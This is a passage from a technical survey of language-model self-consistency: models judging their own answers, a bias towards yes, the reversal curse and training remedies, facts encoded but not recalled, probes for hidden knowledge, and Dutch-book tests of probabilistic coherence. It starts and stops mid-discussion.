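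GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time on average over five tasks, but its scores varied widely. It scored 95.3% on closed-book questions, 75.6% on arithmetic, and only 52.0% on a task that required it to write in keeping with a persona while the prompt asked for the opposite. The closed-book score means that it rejected about one in twenty of its own answers to factual questions when checking them. That figure could understate the problem, because choosing between two options may be easier than judging a single answer with nothing to compare it to. A low score could mean either that the model misjudged its answers or that it failed to write a wrong answer when asked for one.

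Later work compares probabilities instead of choices, and this raises a new difficulty. There are seven noble gases, and a model asked to name one will say "helium" far more often than "oganesson". It may still judge both to be correct. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, worked out how the two should relate in an idealised agent that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong when asked for a right one, or the reverse. For an answer y, they derive

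p(y is correct) / p(y is incorrect) = [p(y when asked for a correct answer) / p(y when asked for an incorrect answer)] × r

The left side comes from judging, and the fraction on the right comes from generating. The factor r compares how readily the agent says y when it believes y is wrong with how readily it says y when it believes y is right. If common words are common in both cases, r is close to 1.

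Suppose a model assigns "helium" a probability of 0.5 when prompted for a noble gas and 0.005 when prompted for something that isn't one. For "oganesson", the two probabilities are 0.001 and 0.00001. The model is 500 times more likely to answer "helium" than "oganesson" when prompted for a noble gas, but the ratio of the two probabilities is 100 for both elements. If r is 1, the model should assign each answer odds of 100 to 1 of being correct, or a probability of about 99%. Comparing the raw probabilities would wrongly show a disagreement about oganesson.

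The second probability is a rough estimate, because language models are not idealised agents and developers seldom train them to give wrong answers on request. The correction still appears to help. Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to match their judgements to the corrected scores. On tests of programming and following instructions, this raised the correlation between the two by up to 27 percentage points more than the best earlier method did.

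Reasoning before answering should narrow this gap, because the model can check a candidate answer before giving it. This would help most where an answer is easier to check than to find, as in much of arithmetic. It would help less with facts the model never learned, such as a person's birthplace, because the model has nothing to check its guess against.

### Ambiguous questions and a tendency to say yes

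Some apparent contradictions may come from a general preference for one reply. The effect on the score depends on the test, as these results for a model that ignores the question show:

| Test and score | Always "yes" | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation: contradictions | 100% | 100% |
| Rules: violation rate | 0% | None, since it accepts no premise |
| "A and B" compared with A and B separately: agreement | 100% | 100% |
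| Judging its own answers: agreement | 100% | 0% |
| Judging its own answers, half of them deliberately wrong: agreement | 50% | 50% |

A model that always answers yes gets the worst possible score on negation and a perfect one on rules. Mixing in deliberately wrong answers, as Li and colleagues did, removes the advantage on rules. For negation, counting "yes, yes" and "no, no" pairs separately helps identify the cause of contradictions. If 19 of 20 contradictions are "yes, yes", a bias towards yes is the likely cause, while an even split suggests another cause. The user gets contradictory answers either way, but a bias may be a fault of the readout rather than a sign that the model has stored conflicting facts.

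The wording can create this bias too. "Is it not correct that Florence is in Italy?" contains a negation, but in ordinary English it invites the answer "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) therefore also uses more neutral pairs that begin "Is it true that" and "Is it false that". Replies can also be ambiguous. Answering "no" to "Is the ground not wet?" could mean that the ground is wet or that it isn't. Gu and Chen count "no" as meaning that it is wet. Their models got both the negated question and the original right in 92–99% of cases, so the ambiguity can't have affected many results.

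Even specialists use "not" in more than one way. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests models on small logic programs that include circular rules. In one of them, x₀ holds if x₁ doesn't, x₁ holds if x₂ doesn't, and x₂ holds if x₀ doesn't. If x₀ holds, then x₁ must not, so x₂ must, and so x₀ must not. One standard convention leaves all three undefined, while under another the program has no solution. When the question specified which convention to use, two frontier models answered everything in the main test correctly, but the open models did not. If one of those two frontier models gives an unexpected answer when the convention isn't specified, it may therefore only be interpreting "not" differently.

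These objections apply less to GPT-5.4-mini's errors on contrapositives than to its errors on double negatives. The contrapositive version of the rain question has one reasonable reading, and its final question, "Is the ground wet?", contains no negative. Without reasoning, the model failed on more than a quarter of such pairs. People also find double negatives such as "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" hard to follow, so errors on them are weaker evidence of a conflict in what the model has learned.

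### How a model can be consistent and wrong

A model's answers can be logically consistent and still be wrong. Three unrelated yes/no questions have eight consistent sets of answers, only one of which is correct. A model that classed whales as fish could also answer that whales have gills and are not mammals, without breaking any of the usual rules about fish. A larger set of rules would expose the error only if it linked whales to something the model had right.

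A bias towards answering yes can produce the same result. If A and B are each true half the time, independently, "A and B" is true in a quarter of cases. A model that accepts every statement is then perfectly consistent and 25% accurate. Ghosh and colleagues report such a case, in which the model called everything true and had a consistency of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.25.

A consistent model that is wrong about every simple statement must still get some compound statements right. If A is true and B is false, but the model labels A false and B true, it will correctly reject "A and B" and correctly accept "A or B". Accuracy on compound statements can therefore overstate a model's knowledge, so researchers need to report its accuracy on simple statements as well.

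## Facts that are stored but cannot be reached from every question

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can answer both "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" and "Who was the first woman to travel to space?", but an autoregressive model trained on that sentence can often answer only the first. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" may do no better than chance when it has to produce A from B. If the model names someone else in reply to the second question, it contradicts its answer to the first. Replying "I don't know" avoids the contradiction, but the model still can't retrieve the fact from that question.

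### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", to be sure that no model had seen them before. They trained GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings that kept the same order. They also included other facts in both orders so that the model could pick up the general pattern. They then tested the model on questions that were not in the training data.

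| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The grading partly explains the 50.0%, because an answer had to match exactly and a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

A model might learn a little about the reverse direction without learning enough to give the right answer. However, tests showed no detectable difference between the probability of the correct name and that of a random name from the training data. The result was the same with other model sizes, another model family, different training settings, a much larger data set and a question-and-answer format. Models can follow the logic, since they easily reverse "A is B" when it is in the prompt, but training on one order does not store the other order in the weights.

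Reversing a fact is a valid test only when the description fits one person. Many people were born in Florence, including Dante, so "Who was born in Florence?" has no single correct answer. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out that each description in the invented data refers to one individual, so the test is fair in this respect.

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked for the child of each parent, it succeeded 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so the matching score for naming the parent is 100%, not 79%. The 33% is also generous, because GPT-4 had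 ten attempts at each question and needed to be right only once.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, although base Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming parents than children. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. Most text that mentions both people probably starts with the famous one, which would produce the gap, but the researchers could only offer this as a hypothesis.

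### Why one order teaches only one direction

Next-token training reduces a quantity called the loss, which has one term for each token. Each term depends only on that token and the ones before it. In the sentence about Daphne Barrington, her name comes before the film's title, so training raises the probability of the title given the name. No term contains the probability of the name given the title, which the reverse question requires. Training could still change that probability as a side effect, because every prediction uses the same weights, but nothing in the loss favors an increase.

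*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier proof for a one-layer transformer that is consistent with this. Training on "A is B" increases the weight from A to B but does not change the weight from B to A. The probability of producing B from A approaches 1, while the probability of producing A from B never rises above that of a random guess.

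A model could in principle get round this by learning that a text collection containing "A is B" is more likely than others to contain "B is A", since writers often vary the order of a sentence. Berglund and colleagues conclude that autoregressive models fail to raise the probability of the second after seeing the first. Larger training sets help only with facts that occur in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute the problem's persistence to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few items to be very common and most to be rare. Even in trillions of tokens, many facts will appear only a few times, perhaps always in the same order.

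### Cures that train the missing direction

Golovneva and colleagues trained on every passage twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks for the same amount of computation. Changing the training objective can also help. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a GLM-family model trained to fill in blanks answered about 80% of a set of reversal questions correctly, while Llama answered none correctly.

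In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what changes inside a model when such a cure works. They compared ordinary next-token training with a masked model and with an autoregressive model that learns to predict each complete fact after seeing a version with part of it hidden. When the hidden part is the name, the model has to produce it with the description already in view. Most facts in the data appeared in both orders, and the test covered those that had appeared only forwards.

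| Data set | Masked model | Autoregressive model with masking | Either one, if the first entity is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbolic facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-token training scored close to 0% throughout. The first two columns don't isolate the effect of the training method, because for the nonsense words and celebrities the masked model was BERT-large and the autoregressive one was the much larger Gemma 3 4B. The last column matters more because it shows that the models could not recover the first entity (A) from the second (B) when training did not hide A. Masking therefore works because it includes practice at predicting A from B, not because it gives a model a general grasp of reversibility.

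Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states for the two directions. If a model stored one fact for both directions, its states for "A is B" and "B is A" should be closer together than those for unrelated facts. They were far apart in both kinds of model. The researchers also trained a linear classifier to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse. It failed to distinguish this step from a jump to an unrelated fact in the autoregressive model with masking, and failed to distinguish the reverse from other facts about the same entity in the masked model. The two directions seem to be stored separately, though a linear test would miss a more complicated link between them.

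There is a remaining puzzle about why masking works at all. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to find A when B stands to the right of the gap. In the reverse question, B stands to the left. Jeon and colleagues explain the transfer for masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens in any order. In a one-layer version, the support that token B gives to the answer A is a product:

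support = α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) measures how strongly B predicts A, regardless of B's position in the sentence, and α is the attention from the gap, where A is hidden, to B's position. Training on the forward sentence with A hidden raises Y(A, B). Moving B to the other side of the gap changes only α. Under assumptions they call an idealisation, Jeon and colleagues prove that attention in the two arrangements is positively correlated on average. Experiments with two large diffusion models fit the prediction.

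This account is compatible with separate entries. Y(A, B) and Y(B, A) are different numbers, and training raises Y(A, B) only when A is the hidden token. That would explain why random masking works, since it hides each entity some of the time, and why the table contains zeros.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) traces how two larger diffusion models look up a fact, and gives similar evidence. The first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation into the position of whichever entity is visible. The next few layers use this mixture as a lookup key, so the key varies with both the phrasing and the direction of the question. An edit fitted to a single sentence carried over poorly to paraphrases. Fitting the edit to many partly hidden versions of the sentence, and writing separate forward and reverse associations, raised correct answers to reverse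 questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in one model and from 20.3% to 83.6% in the other. Published editing methods for autoregressive models gain less than three percentage points on such questions.

### Reversal without reversed facts

All these methods make the model predict the first entity given the second. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this. They kept next-token training and added what they call an identity bridge, which consists of sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice".

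Their theorem concerns a one-layer transformer that learns who is married to whom. The model gives equal attention to the name and the relation, the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband", and the vector for the identity relation is zero. A single weight matrix then determines the score of every answer. Many matrices score every right answer in the training data above every wrong one by a fixed margin, and gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). If training covers only husbands, Bob's wife scores the same as every other woman, but adding the identity bridge makes her score higher than all other candidates.

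A simplified case with one couple, ignoring the relation words, shows how sentences without information can have this effect:

| | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "Alice" | 1 (identity) | x |
| Score for "Bob" | 1 (husband) | 1 (identity) |

Training fixes three of the entries but not x, the reverse fact. The nuclear norm of this matrix is √5 (about 2.24) when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so the preference for a small norm fills in the reverse fact. Without the identity sentences, the two entries marked "identity" would be 0 and the norm would be 1 + |x|, so the same preference would leave x at 0.

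The remedy is less reliable in a real language model. Ma and colleagues trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on 100 randomly paired names, and it answered about 50% of reverse questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone. The sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work, so they had to write it as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Repeating the forward facts six times also helped a great deal. The model tended to learn a shortcut from these sentences, copying the name in the question and answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers and about 10% when they were three tokens long.

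These results disprove the strong claim that an autoregressive model can only answer a reverse question if training has shown it that direction. In the successful version, the model is still trained to predict Alice's name, but from a sentence that does not contain Bob's. However, the theorem assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites, and the sentences that worked state explicitly how the two relations combine. Ordinary text rarely does this for every couple, so the theorem gives little reason to expect the reversal curse to disappear on its own.

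### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

A model can fail to retrieve a stored fact even when the question runs in the same direction as the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with invented biographies, which Zucchet and colleagues later adapted. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 people, with facts such as birth date, university and employer. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. To pass, a model had to learn what the questions meant from the first group and take the answers for the second group from their biographies.

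Accuracy depended on how the biographies were written. A companion paper, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports 9.7% accuracy when each person had a single biography with the sentences in a fixed order, and more than 96% when each had five versions with different wording and shuffled sentences. Some of the 9.7% may come from guessing, because many of the employers are based in New York. The models trained on single biographies could reproduce them but could not reliably answer questions about them. Using larger models, training for longer and teaching the question format in other ways did not solve this.

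Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find where the models stored the information. With varied biographies, the probes could read almost everything about a person from the model's internal state at the person's name. With a single biography, the information was spread over the other words of the text. The training task probably explains this. If the employer always follows the same four sentences, the model can predict it from all of them together, so training does little to tie it to the name. The model may then fail to answer a question that gives the name without those sentences.

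Varying the biographies of only some people also raised accuracy for the rest, so text about celebrities, whom many writers describe in different ways, may help a model organise what it learns about obscure people. Mixing question-and-answer pairs for half of the people into the original training raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even when each person had only one biography. A separate, later stage of question training may come too late to change how the model stored the facts.

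In this test, masked models like BERT could not extract facts after training on questions, no matter how varied the biographies were, unless the answer was one word or several independent words, such as the day, month and year of a birth date. BERT-large's success at reversing facts about invented celebrities therefore doesn't show that masked training makes knowledge accessible in general. In that experiment, the model had to fill a gap in a sentence like those it had trained on, which is easier than answering a new question.

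### Encoding and recall in current models

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, to test whether a model that can complete a fact in its original context can still fail to answer a question about it. Such a test can be run even on models like GPT-5, which nobody can retrain with shuffled biographies. WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each, and they ran it on 13 models.

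One fact is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two questions test whether the model encodes this fact. In one, the model receives the Wikipedia passage up to the word "bassist" and has to complete it. In the other, it receives the same passage followed by a question. Four more questions test knowledge without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, in different wordings, and two ask for the band. Another four are multiple-choice versions of these. The model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half of the gradable answers are right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one encoding test, and as known if it passes all four knowledge tests.

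| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

For GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, 25–33% of all the facts in the test were encoded but could not be recalled without reasoning. Scale mostly improved encoding. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% to 23%, while the share that were encoded but could not be recalled grew. Rare facts were also mostly encoded but harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. It could recall 63.3% of the facts it had encoded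 from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

Passing at least one of two questions is easier than passing all four. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage, and that the results were independent. It would be counted as encoding 99% of facts and knowing 66%. That gap of 33 points is about the size of GPT-5's, even though the passage made no difference.

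Real results on the different questions are not independent, and figures from Calderon and colleagues help to show how much of the recall gap comes from the way recall is defined. Of the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. If the benchmark had used only the direct questions, which have the same answer as the encoding tests, about 17% of encoded facts would have counted as recall failures instead of 35%. Roughly half of GPT-5's gap therefore comes from also requiring the reverse direction. The other half is harder to attribute to the definition. When the researchers raised the pass mark from 50% to 99%, the leading models still encoded nearly all facts, so the passage in the encoding tests evidently makes questions much easier.

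The effect of the passage is less certain. It repeats, word for word, text that the models very probably saw in training, so a model that completes it may be continuing memorised text, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite biographies without being able to answer questions about them. If so, it is still fair to call the fact "encoded", but the word means less than it would for a person who said they knew something but couldn't quite recall it.

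Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing, which seems to conflict with the results on paraphrases. But they compared models' average success rates under two styles of wording, and these averages may match even when the answers to many individual questions change. Faghih and colleagues showed with GPT-4.1 that gains and losses from rewording can cancel.

Models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce an answer, but in multiple choice nine of the 13 did better on reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models hold the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. However, the forward association alone could also explain the multiple-choice results. When a question about Bobby Paterson's band includes "Love and Money" among the options,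 the model can start from that name, retrieve the band's bassist and match him to the question. Success in multiple choice therefore cannot show that the reverse association exists, and the evidence from Coda-Forno and colleagues suggests that it would have to be learned separately.

### What reasoning recovers

With reasoning turned on, models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. This is surprising because the questions need no chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Reasoning might make answers more varied, so that the model is right by chance more often. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model retrieve the fact itself, as people sometimes recall a name by thinking about where they heard it.

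These models became more consistently right with reasoning, so more varied answers can't be the main reason. The Gemma 3 models with at least 4 billion parameters, which the researchers only told to think step by step, did show the pattern expected from more varied answers. They were more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts but less likely to be right nearly every time.

Reasoning recovered less than 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded, a much smaller share than of the facts they had encoded. This supports the view that reasoning helps models retrieve stored facts rather than infer them, because inference should work even when the fact itself is missing, provided that the model knows enough related facts. But as the researchers partly concede, a model that has never stored a fact about an obscure band probably lacks the related facts too, so the comparison does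 not rule out inference.

Reasoning could help with reverse questions by letting a model turn one reverse question into several forward ones. For example, it can list bands that it associates with Friends Again, recall the members of each and stop when it reaches Bobby Paterson. With reasoning, GPT-5's recall rose by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct questions, which shrank the difference between the two from 9 points to 2. Most of the reversal curse on this benchmark therefore disappears when the model reasons, but it remains in quick answers and in facts that a model mentions in passing while writing about something else.

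### Right answers that a model never gives

WikiProfile relies entirely on a model's answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with internal states to find out whether models hold knowledge that they don't express. The researchers tested three open models with seven to nine billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Each model answered every question 1,000 times. If the data set's correct answer was not among the replies, they added it to the list of candidate answers.

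They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The score can be external, meaning that it is based on the model's output probabilities, either the probability of generating the answer or the probability of "True" when the model judges the answer. It can also come from a probe, here a linear classifier applied to the model's internal state after the question and answer. If K is higher with the probe than with every external score, Gekhman and colleagues call the difference hidden knowledge.

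Their example is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
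| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, although the model would usually answer "BMW" and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. But K depends only on the order of the scores. The probe gave even its top-ranked answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability of 0.465, which taken at face value means that the answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

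Averaged over all three models, K was 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best external score, so an external K of 0.50 would correspond to 0.70 with the probe. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. The share was 7.2% under a stricter count, which included only questions where the model had generated no correct answer in any wording and gave the added correct answer a probability below 1%.

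### Whether a probe finds knowledge or adds it

When the probe succeeds on a question such as who makes the Volvo B58, the information about that fact has to come from the language model. The probe is itself trained, but Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps with the test facts. Training it on half as many questions worked almost as well. A linear classifier also has little capacity to work out an answer by itself.

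The probe could still learn general clues to what a right answer looks like, because the internal state it reads reflects the candidate's wording as well as any knowledge about it. In its training data, the right answer was always the model's own top answer and matched the data set's wording exactly, while the wrong answers came from sampling at a high temperature, which can produce odd replies. The probe might therefore learn to give higher scores to tidy answers in the style of the data set, and the correct answers that the researchers added to the test lists had exactly that style. This is unlikely to account for the whole effect, since many wrong candidates are ordinary names too. Adding wrong names in the same style and checking how often the probe ranks them first would show how much the style contributes.

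Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one. They did this because a probe trained on a mixture of questions that the model can and cannot answer may learn to recognise whether the model knows the subject. That would help it predict errors across questions, but not choose between two answers to the same question. They did not test how much training the probe this way mattered.

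The comparison with the external scores is also uneven, because the probe had 2,000 labelled examples and the model had only a prompt. Some of the 40% gap could come from the labels. Training the language model to judge answers on the same examples would make the comparison fairer. If that closed the gap, the model could already use the information and only the readout had failed. If the gap remained, there would be better reason to say that the knowledge is hidden from the model's own output.

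In every setting, ranking candidate answers by the probability of "True" worked better than ranking them by the probability of generating them, so the models could recognise some correct answers that they were unlikely to give. Calderon and colleagues suspect that much apparently hidden knowledge is of this kind and that models would express it in the right context. But they studied much larger models and did not use probes, so their results can't show whether the 9% would remain in a model such as GPT-5.

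So far, the probe has been of limited practical use. The three models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly when they took the most likely token at each step. Generating 1,000 answers and choosing the one that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, this method would have reached 32.0%.

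## Testing a model's probabilities against the rules of probability

Two yes/no answers either contradict each other or they don't, but two probabilities can disagree by any amount. A model's probabilities, for example about the life of a composer, are incoherent if they break any of these rules:

| Rule | Formula | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation sum to 1 | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Born in Florence 0.7, not born in Florence 0.6 |
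| Options sum to 1 if exactly one of them is true | P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) = 1 | Florence 0.5, Rome 0.4, anywhere else 0.4 |
| A part is no likelier than the whole | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | Florence 0.6, Italy 0.5 |
| Law of total probability | P(X) = P(Z) × P(X if Z) + P(not Z) × P(X if not Z) | Born in Italy 0.5; wrote operas 0.8 if so and 0.4 if not; wrote operas 0.7 (should be 0.6) |

Other rules follow from these. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rules, including P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

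Like the tests of logical consistency, these checks need no answer key. But they are informative only when they compare answers to different prompts. Within a single prompt, the last step of the model's computation rescales the probabilities of all possible next tokens so that they always sum to 1.

### Betting against a model

In 1937, Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that combines all these rules into one test. Each stated probability becomes the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and a bettor can buy or sell tickets at those prices. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists. Coherent probabilities rule out a Dutch book because, when all the prices come from one distribution, every bet has an expected gain of zero under that distribution. Any combination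 of bets then also has an expected gain of zero, so it can't make a profit in every case.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked:

profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is the bettor's gain in outcome j. The minimum is taken over outcomes and the maximum over sets of bets, so the result is the bettor's worst-case gain with the best set of bets. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

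In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's next daily return would be between −1 and 0 standard deviations, and 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1. For the whole range from −1 to 1, it gave 0.8167 instead of the sum, 0.7833. If tickets that pay 1 are priced at these probabilities, a bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third and pays out a third. If it falls outside, none of the tickets pays. Either way, the bettor keeps 0.0111.

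The profit is also the smallest number for which changing each probability by at most that much can make the set coherent. In the example, raising the probabilities of the two narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lowering that of the wide one by the same amount makes them agree. For a statement and its negation, the profit is half the amount by which their sum differs from 1, so probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.15.

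Paleka and colleagues also use guaranteed profit, but their bettor trades with a market maker that sets prices on a logarithmic scale. For a statement with probability p and its negation with probability q, the profit is

−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

The logarithmic version gives 0.010 for the pair 0.5 and 0.6 but 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01, although both sums miss 1 by 0.1. It penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily, which makes sense if the difference between a 1% and an 11% risk matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

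### Fifteen models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

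The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For a statement and its negation, those profits would correspond to probabilities whose sum differs from 1 by about 0.004 and 0.4. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, so it can't explain even the 0.002 profit.

Accuracy varied much less. The models' Brier scores, the mean squared difference between the probability a model gave and the outcome (1 or 0), ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The difference in profit was statistically clear for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, but the difference in Brier score was clear for only 32. The choice of subject probably explains much of the narrow range of Brier scores. Daily stock returns are so hard to predict that a forecaster who knew only how often a normal distribution falls in each range would score about 0.205. Accuracy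 could vary more on questions where knowledge helps more.

More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues had found something similar with older models such as GPT-4o. Inconsistency on some of their checks had a correlation above 0.9 with the Brier score, but other checks were of little use for judging accuracy. Incoherence is therefore a useful warning of inaccuracy before the outcomes are known, though making a forecaster more coherent need not make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy some of the checks, the forecasts did not improve on the other checks or in accuracy.

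### Irrelevant remarks and visible answers

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. Some irrelevant remarks increased its incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came when the prompt said that the user had a gut feeling the probability was around 70%, or that the user felt optimistic. Answers also became significantly less coherent when the prompt said that the user's phone battery was at 70%, or that the user had drunk coffee that morning.

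An irrelevant number can pull every answer towards itself, so that the probabilities of a statement and its negation no longer sum to 1. Suppose the number is 0.7 and the model moves each probability a tenth of the way towards it. Probabilities of 0.4 for a statement and 0.6 for its negation would become 0.43 and 0.61, which sum to 1.04.

Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent, but instructing it to start from those frequencies and then apply its judgment made it less coherent. Randomness was not the main cause of the incoherence, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five repeats.

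When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect with questions about future political, economic and social events. They tested three models on 30 sets of related questions. Across separate chats, most sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one chat, the share of sets that allowed one fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These models can evidently apply the rules well enough to make their probabilities consistent when all of them are in the same context, but that does not mean the probabilities come from one stored distribution.

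This also limits what one can conclude from GPT-5's nearly perfect result in Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. They asked the model how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden each were to win certain states in the 2020 US election, and told it to answer as if the result were unknown. The sum of the two probabilities for a state differed from 1 by 0.00004 on average, compared with 0.248 for people who had answered the same questions before the election. But the six questions about single states came first, and GPT-5 could see its last seven answers, so it could always see the first probability for a state when it gave the second.

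GPT-5 did worse on questions about two states. In 18.8% of cases, it gave a combination, such as Trump winning both Ohio and Missouri, a higher probability than one of its parts. People did so in 58.5% of cases. The count includes violations as small as one percentage point, and most of GPT-5's were small.

### Errors that resemble human ones

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models to estimate probabilities for pairs of events in 2025, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the estimates into sums that should equal zero under the rules of probability. How far a sum was from zero depended mainly on how many more terms it added than it subtracted, as it does with people's estimates.

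One explanation of the human pattern, the Bayesian Sampler, assumes that a person has coherent underlying probabilities but draws only a few mental samples from them and combines these with a prior centred on 0.5. For an event with an underlying probability θ, the average answer is then

N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

where N is the number of samples and β is the strength of the prior. With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. The extra 0.1 cancels if a sum adds and subtracts the same number of terms, but not otherwise:

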